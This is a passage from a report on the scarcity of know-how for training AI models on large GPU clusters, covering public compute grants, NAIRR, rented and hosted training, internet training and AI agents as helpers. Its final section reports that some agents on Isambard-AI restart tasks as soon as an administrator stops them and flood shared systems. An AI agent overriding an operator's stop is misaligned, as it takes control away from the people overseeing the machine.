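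Both tables leave out some people with the right skills. Imbue and the Swiss supercomputing centre relied on engineers from NVIDIA, Dell, HPE and Voltage Park, who may know more about large clusters than many of their customers do. The tables also leave out people who have done the work and moved on to something else. On the other hand, someone who changed employers during the year could count twice, and the two totals overlap because some staff at the large developers run both mid-size and large jobs.

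Even so, the people who work on large clusters are a small part of the field. CSET's list of published AI researchers in the United States alone had about 27,000 email addresses in 2022. The middle estimate of the number of people who work on large clusters is 1,200 worldwide, and many of them are engineers who would never have appeared on such a list.

We can't tell from the estimate whether these people are scarce because the skill is hard to learn or because few employers have large clusters. Rao's comment that infrastructure roles were growing suggests that people learn the skill once they have a cluster to work on. A better test would be to see whether teams that have never had GPUs learn it when they get them.

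## Attempts to let more people train at cluster scale

Governments, companies and volunteers have tried several ways to let more people train on clusters. Each attempt is a rough test of whether the barrier is access to GPUs or know-how. If access is the only barrier, free GPU-hours should be enough to produce many new teams that can train on a cluster, but they will do little for teams that lack know-how unless those teams also get better software or expert help.

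### The UK's free supercomputers

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies free time on public supercomputers. The largest is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. Its main part opened in July 2025 and has 5,280 NVIDIA GPUs in 1,320 nodes. The other original machine was Cambridge's Dawn, which the programme replaced with the newer Zenith in October 2026.

The consultancy London Economics evaluated the first stage for the government and, according to Salmon, counted 414 projects from 43 universities. The vast majority of users it surveyed said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. This is good evidence that the machines were useful, but a survey of users would have missed people who never got in or gave up on applying, and a new product doesn't necessarily involve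 training on more than one node.

The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* says that every call for applications has drawn more requests than the machine could meet. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), says that training a large language model from scratch wasn't possible in the UK before Isambard-AI. So at least some teams had been held back by the lack of a machine.

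However, *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources*, an undated project brief from the UK research-computing group SHAREing, calls the use of large shared machines for AI "surprisingly low" and says that researchers often prefer to buy their own, weaker hardware. It suggests that they are used to notebooks, immediate results and full control of a machine, while on a shared supercomputer they have to submit a job and wait. These are guesses that the project was meant to check, and the brief may predate Isambard-AI.

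### What a grant buys

AIRR's smallest award of GPU-hours is the Gateway grant, which is open to first-time users (UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). Innovator grants are mid-size (UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*), and the largest awards are for AI in science (call reposted by Startup Networks, *AIRR compute opportunity*). There is also a grant for small companies (University of Bristol, *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*). The table's last two columns show how long the maximum award would last on jobs of different sizes.

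| Grant | Maximum GPU-hours | On 64 GPUs | On 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 6.5 days | 10 hours |
| Rapid Access, for small companies | 20,000 | 13 days | 20 hours |
| Innovator | 150,000 | 14 weeks | 6 days |
| AI for Science | 1,000,000 | 21 months | 6 weeks |

A Gateway project must use its GPU-hours within three months. Spread evenly, they would keep 4.6 GPUs running around the clock. That is not many more than the four GPUs the typical academic in the Brown University survey already had, though those were usually available only for days at a time. Running one job on 64 GPUs for a week, the test of experience suggested earlier, takes 10,752 GPU-hours, slightly more than the grant. A project that has used 90% of its hours can request a one-time addition of half the original award, which would be enough to complete the week.

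The largest grant, a million GPU-hours, is enough for a serious training run. At 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, it amounts to 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under half of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3 and about 4% of what it took to train Llama 3. Isambard-AI could supply at most 46 such grants a year, and only if nobody else used it.

The machine's rules make long runs harder. BriCS's *Job scheduling* sets a 24-hour limit per job to keep the queue moving and let engineers install security updates. A six-week run on 1,000 GPUs would therefore take at least 42 jobs, each saving its progress for the next. At Llama 3's failure rate, hardware faults would add about 20 more stops. Even without these faults, the user would have to learn checkpointing and automatic restarts, which someone running a short job on one node can ignore.

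BriCS's *Resource management* also says that projects should use their hours evenly, and that quick access to small amounts of computing takes priority over keeping the whole machine busy. A million GPU-hours spread evenly over a six-month grant would keep only 228 GPUs running. Users may still request larger jobs within their limits, but the policy favours many users over a few big training runs, which is reasonable for a public service.

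None of the grants includes money. A team that needs an engineer has to pay for one from another source.

### How many projects used many nodes?

Neither the evaluation as Salmon describes it nor the university's accounts give the number of nodes per job, but the machine's size limits how many GPUs each project can use on average. *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026), a presentation by the people who run Isambard-AI, reports about 850 current projects and 3,800 users. Even with every GPU busy, that is about six GPUs per project and fewer than 1.5 per user. Some projects certainly use far more at times, but most can't be doing so regularly.

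The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* gives GPU-hours for a few projects. A large total doesn't always mean a large job. A finance project used 50,000 GPU-hours to train over 600 models, an average of about 83 GPU-hours per model. One four-GPU node can provide that in less than a day, so the team may never have needed two nodes at once.

UK-LLM, led by University College London, is a better candidate. It trains language models from scratch for Welsh, Cornish and other languages and has used more than half a million GPU-hours. That could mean 1,000 GPUs for three weeks or 57 GPUs for a year. Either way, the team has probably done real cluster training, because a model of the size that this much compute implies would take far too long to train on one node.

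The most ambitious example is Pleiades 2, a model for studying Alzheimer's disease from the company Prima Mente. The university says the model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 80 trillion tokens, and that the company had access to a million GPU-hours. An ordinary dense model would need 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations for this, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is more than Llama 3 took, and about 33 times what a million GPU-hours could supply at 400 trillion operations a second per GPU. The figures could be right if the model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, or if 80 trillion tokens were available and the training used only some of them.

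A handful of success stories chosen by the university can't show the success rate either. BriCS could settle the question by publishing, from its scheduling records, how many projects kept a job running on 64 or more GPUs and how many tried and stopped.

### A billion files

Gilham and colleagues describe an incident on Isambard-AI involving a capable researcher who had a new idea and an award of hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, but didn't know how the machine worked. The researcher scaled up an existing program, which created about a billion small files.

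The storage system keeps an index entry for every file, and engineers fix the number of entries when they set it up. The files averaged only about 60 kilobytes, but there were enough of them to use up the entries, and the computer went down. Engineers limited the number of files per user and asked people to delete what they could. Several other projects had more than 100 million files each.

The user hadn't known that the number of files mattered. It would hardly have mattered on a private machine, and skill in machine learning wouldn't have helped. Gilham and colleagues also blame their own lack of safeguards, and note that the number of users had risen quickly while the users' backgrounds had changed. The user lacked know-how, but a limit in the software could have prevented the problem without teaching them anything.

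Personal help is hard to provide at this scale. BriCS has about 35 staff and more than 100 users for each of them. The University of Utah's computing centre has about 45 users for each of its 45 staff, who include students and interns, according to figures in a presentation by Atkins, Miller and Cuma (2026), in *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*. At either ratio, staff have little time to help one team work out why its job hangs.

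BriCS's own staff are a more encouraging case. BriCS had no operations team when it began work on Isambard-AI in late 2023, and less than two years later it was running one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The manufacturer, HPE, built the system, so BriCS didn't have to learn everything alone, but London Economics found that the programme had increased the skills of the people who run the machines. Public supercomputers may train more cluster engineers among their staff than among their users.

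### The US national resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the American equivalent, but it shares out time on many existing machines instead of relying on one or two new ones. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and had reached about 900 research teams and educators after two and a half years.

The pilot was small compared with demand. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* put its early capacity at about 5,000 H100s, with about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours available to AI projects. Training DeepSeek-V3 once would have used most of those hours. By the end of the first year, researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. That is about thirty times the early supply, though the comparison is rough because a node-hour can include several GPU-hours and the supply changed over time. Divided evenly among the 250 projects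 supported that year, 3.3 million hours comes to about 13,000 each, which isn't much more than a Gateway grant in the UK.

Getting the hours also takes time. Atkins and colleagues describe a process in which applicants submit a proposal of under three pages, get a decision within three months, and wait another one to three weeks before they can start work. The committee that matches projects to machines may change the number of hours or the type of machine. UKRI aims to give Gateway users access about a month after they apply.

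NAIRR provides slightly more direct evidence about know-how. A working group surveyed its users and found that many needed more guidance, didn't know what was available, struggled with the initial set-up or preferred to develop their work locally first, according to Knuth, in *At the Intersection of AI and High-Performance Computing*. Free computing time alone therefore wasn't enough for some users. But these are beginners' problems, which arise before a user has a large training run that a slow network link or a loss spike could disrupt.

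In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation set up an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports an award of $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will run a single portal and provide documentation, training and user support. Its director, Frank Würthwein, wants to make AI resources "genuinely usable", which suggests that formal access hasn't always been enough.

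The award comes to $7 million a year for the whole country, so most teams will get documents and classes, not an engineer of their own. NSF also plans regional hubs that will train people to use the computers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* points out that an older NSF programme, ACCESS, already offers computing time in steps, from small awards with quick approval to large competitive ones, and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Similar steps could let people learn on 8 GPUs, then 64, then 512, if each award came with help for the next step. ACCESS's current funding is due to end in 2027.

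### Open software and classes

Open training software has automated much of what used to be specialist work. With Megatron or PyTorch, a user specifies how many ways to split the tables, the layers and the data. The software then places the pieces on the GPUs, sends messages between them and saves the checkpoints. The user no longer has to write a ring exchange or work out how a sharded optimiser should update its slice of the parameters.

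The basics of training on several nodes don't take long to teach. A course that BriCS ran with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, included a one-hour session on moving a PyTorch job from one node to several, according to its programme (BriCS, 2026). Someone who completes the session can probably start a job on 16 nodes.

The accounts of Upstage and Apertus showed that starting a job is the easier part. The software runs the layout the user chooses, even if it wastes a third of the chips. Upstage began with open code but still had to track down its own storage and speed problems before it could finish on schedule. Free software seems to have lowered the skill needed to start much more than the skill needed to finish a long run efficiently.

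Making these tools public has also let people learn about cluster-scale training without a job at one of the few companies that had written their own. Students can now read the code, but they learn much less from reading about a fault that appears on 256 nodes than from having to fix one.

### Rented clusters

A team with money can rent a cluster from a cloud company, which connects the machines, installs the scheduling software and replaces broken nodes. Imbue had to do much of this work itself in 2024. The customer still has to choose the layout and training settings, and write or adapt the code.

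Providers differ in how much of the work they take off the customer's hands. In *ClusterMAX 3.0*, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) reviewed 77 providers for SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries. They tested networks, storage, scheduling, monitoring and support, and SemiAnalysis has interviewed more than 200 customers. The ratings are meant for a reader who has money for computing but has never managed a large group of machines, so they roughly measure how well a provider makes up for missing know-how.

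Only 19 of the 77 providers earned a medal, and another 15 got a "participation ribbon" for doing the bare minimum. CoreWeave and Nebius, which specialise in renting out GPUs, came top, ahead of much larger companies such as Google and Microsoft, so customers can't rely on a famous name. They can't rely on last year's ranking either, because several providers dropped one or more levels between editions.

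These ratings combine reliability with price, security and other qualities, so they don't show how often a job would fail at each provider. Failure rates can differ widely even within one company, as they did almost threefold between Meta's two research clusters. For a 512-GPU job, that could mean a hardware failure about once a week on one cluster and about every two and a half days on the other. A new team may not be able to tell which kind of cluster it has rented until its job is running.

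Money doesn't guarantee a cluster when chips are scarce. Nanos and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that "GPU supply has gone to zero", and that Nebius could charge new AI companies what it liked. That is an exaggeration, but small customers do have trouble getting access to chips, and neither skill nor a moderate budget will solve that.

### Hosted training

Some providers also run the training itself. *Reducing the Barriers to Entry for Foundation Model Training* (2024) argued early on for "training-as-a-service", in which customers would no longer have to manage computing, storage and networks.

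Thinking Machines, a US start-up, launched a service of this kind, Tinker, in October 2025. The customer writes a training program that runs on an ordinary computer and calls a few functions:

1. One sends a batch of data and computes the gradients.
2. Another uses the gradients to update the parameters.
3. Others generate text from the current model or save its state.

With Tinker, Thinking Machines chooses the GPUs, divides the model among them and deals with failures. The customer controls the data, the measure of error and settings such as the learning rate. For this kind of work, the customer needs almost none of the know-how described in this report except the parts about learning.

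At its launch, Tinker could only adjust existing open models, using a method called LoRA. A model's parameters are stored in large tables of numbers. LoRA freezes these and trains two narrow tables alongside each large one. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, two tables 32 numbers wide add about 524,000 trainable parameters to the original 67 million, or 0.8%. Many customers can then share the GPUs that hold the frozen model, which keeps the price down. Pre-training a new model changes every parameter and uses the whole cluster, so customers can't share the cluster in the same way.

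Hosted training lets many users train models without doing any cluster engineering, leaving that work to the provider's staff. If most researchers can get what they want this way, few people will need to learn to run a cluster, and the number who know how might even fall.

It also does not lower the price of a large run. *Reducing the Barriers to Entry for Foundation Model Training* estimates that better handling of failures could roughly halve the cost of training on 50,000 GPUs. The same paper projects that the GPU cost of the largest training run will rise to $19 billion in 2028. That forecast assumes that models keep growing as fast as they did in the years before 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 has since shown how much a better design can save. Even so, halving the cost makes little difference to a team that has a hundredth of the money it needs.

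### Training over the internet

Another approach combines GPUs in different places over ordinary internet connections, but synchronous training is too slow this way. When 112 H100s train a model with 10 billion parameters on batches of 4 million tokens, each step takes about 5 seconds to compute, at 400 trillion operations a second per GPU. Sending and receiving the 20 GB of gradients over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than 5 minutes.

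DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many steps, often 100 to 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model.
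5. Every site takes the updated model and starts again.

With 100 steps between exchanges, the sites in the example compute for 9 minutes and then communicate for about 5. Sending the differences as 8-bit numbers halves the communication time, so the GPUs would compute 77% of the time. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the model learn slightly less from the same data. The developer also has more settings to choose.

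The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way in late 2024. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s across three continents. By the rule of six, that took 6 × 10²² operations, about a 600th of Llama 3's total. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model also trained over the internet, had 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training took about an 80th of Llama 3's total, but the leading developers' runs have also grown since Llama 3.

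The method helps more with access to hardware than with know-how. It lets owners of scattered GPUs work together, and if one site drops out, the others can continue. But each site still needs working nodes, and someone has to design an unusual training method and make sure that participants don't send in bad updates. Prime Intellect itself used a single cluster of 512 H200s for INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model from 2025 that it built by further training an existing model. This suggests that a cluster is still the better choice for a team that can get one, even if the team knows how to train over the internet.

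### AI agents as cluster engineers

AI agents might make up for some of the missing expertise. In these programs, a language model carries out tasks by running commands and reading the results. Agents can read documentation, write training code and try one setting after another at any hour.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an early independent test in 2024. It gave agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a training program faster. With two hours per attempt, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With 32 hours in total, the humans scored about twice as high as the agents. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the human lead in that test is weak evidence about today's agents. The tasks also used at most eight H100s, so they tested work at research scale.

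Gilham and colleagues observe that on Isambard-AI, a real cluster, people use language models to avoid spending time learning supercomputing, and that operators can't force an agent to read the documentation any more than they can force a human. The operators have seen programs request updates from the scheduler ten times a second, and searches of the entire file system. Some agents repair their own work so persistently that they restart a task as soon as an administrator stops it, which makes faults harder to isolate.

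BriCS is responding with its own agents and with "skills", short files of instructions for a user's agent on how to work on Isambard-AI. An AI model writes the files from the centre's documentation, and staff can add to them. BriCS is also testing an agent that drafts first answers to support requests, which a person then checks. If this works, an expert's advice could reach thousands of users at almost no extra cost. In July 2026, only early users had the files, and BriCS had not yet measured whether they made anyone more productive.

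There is a good case that agents will spread the skill. Much of what a new team lacks is already public but hard to find at the right moment, and agents are good at finding it. They can also monitor a job around the clock. Upstage's job could wait hours for someone to restart it. An agent that restarted it within five minutes would cut the time lost from about 7% to 2%, without the company hiring anyone. It might also spot problems that the automatic retries couldn't fix, such as expired GPU licences.

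The opposite argument is that agents give the biggest advantage to whoever has the most chips for testing the agents' ideas. Suppose an agent tests 20 layouts for ten minutes each on 1,000 GPUs. That takes about 3,300 GPU-hours, which is a third of a Gateway grant but only two minutes on a cluster with 100,000 GPUs. The companies that make the best agents can also use them first and train them on years of private logs from failed jobs. A small team's agent will have information about published faults, but the team's main problem may be a fault that appears only at full size.

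Agents may make it ordinary for a small group to run 500 GPUs while also giving the largest developers an even bigger lead at 100,000. The evidence that agents help smaller groups seems stronger for mid-size jobs, because so many of the faults there turned out to have documented fixes. But an inexperienced team still has to recognise when its agent is wrong. Argonne's specialists trained for more than 17,000 steps before they noticed that some parameters weren't changing, and a beginner whose agent reported a healthy loss would have had even less reason to check.
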